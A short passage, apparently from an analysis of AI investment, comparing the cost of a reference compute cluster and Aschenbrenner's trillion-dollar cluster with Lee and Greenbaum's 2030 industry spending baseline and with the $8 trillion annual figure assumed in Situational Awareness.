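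The reference cluster would take about 16% of Lee and Greenbaum's industry baseline of $1.58 trillion for 2030, and Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would take 63%. The trillion-dollar cluster's share is much smaller in *Situational Awareness*, because Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest about $8 trillion in AI in 2030 alone, more than Lee and Greenbaum's total for all six years.
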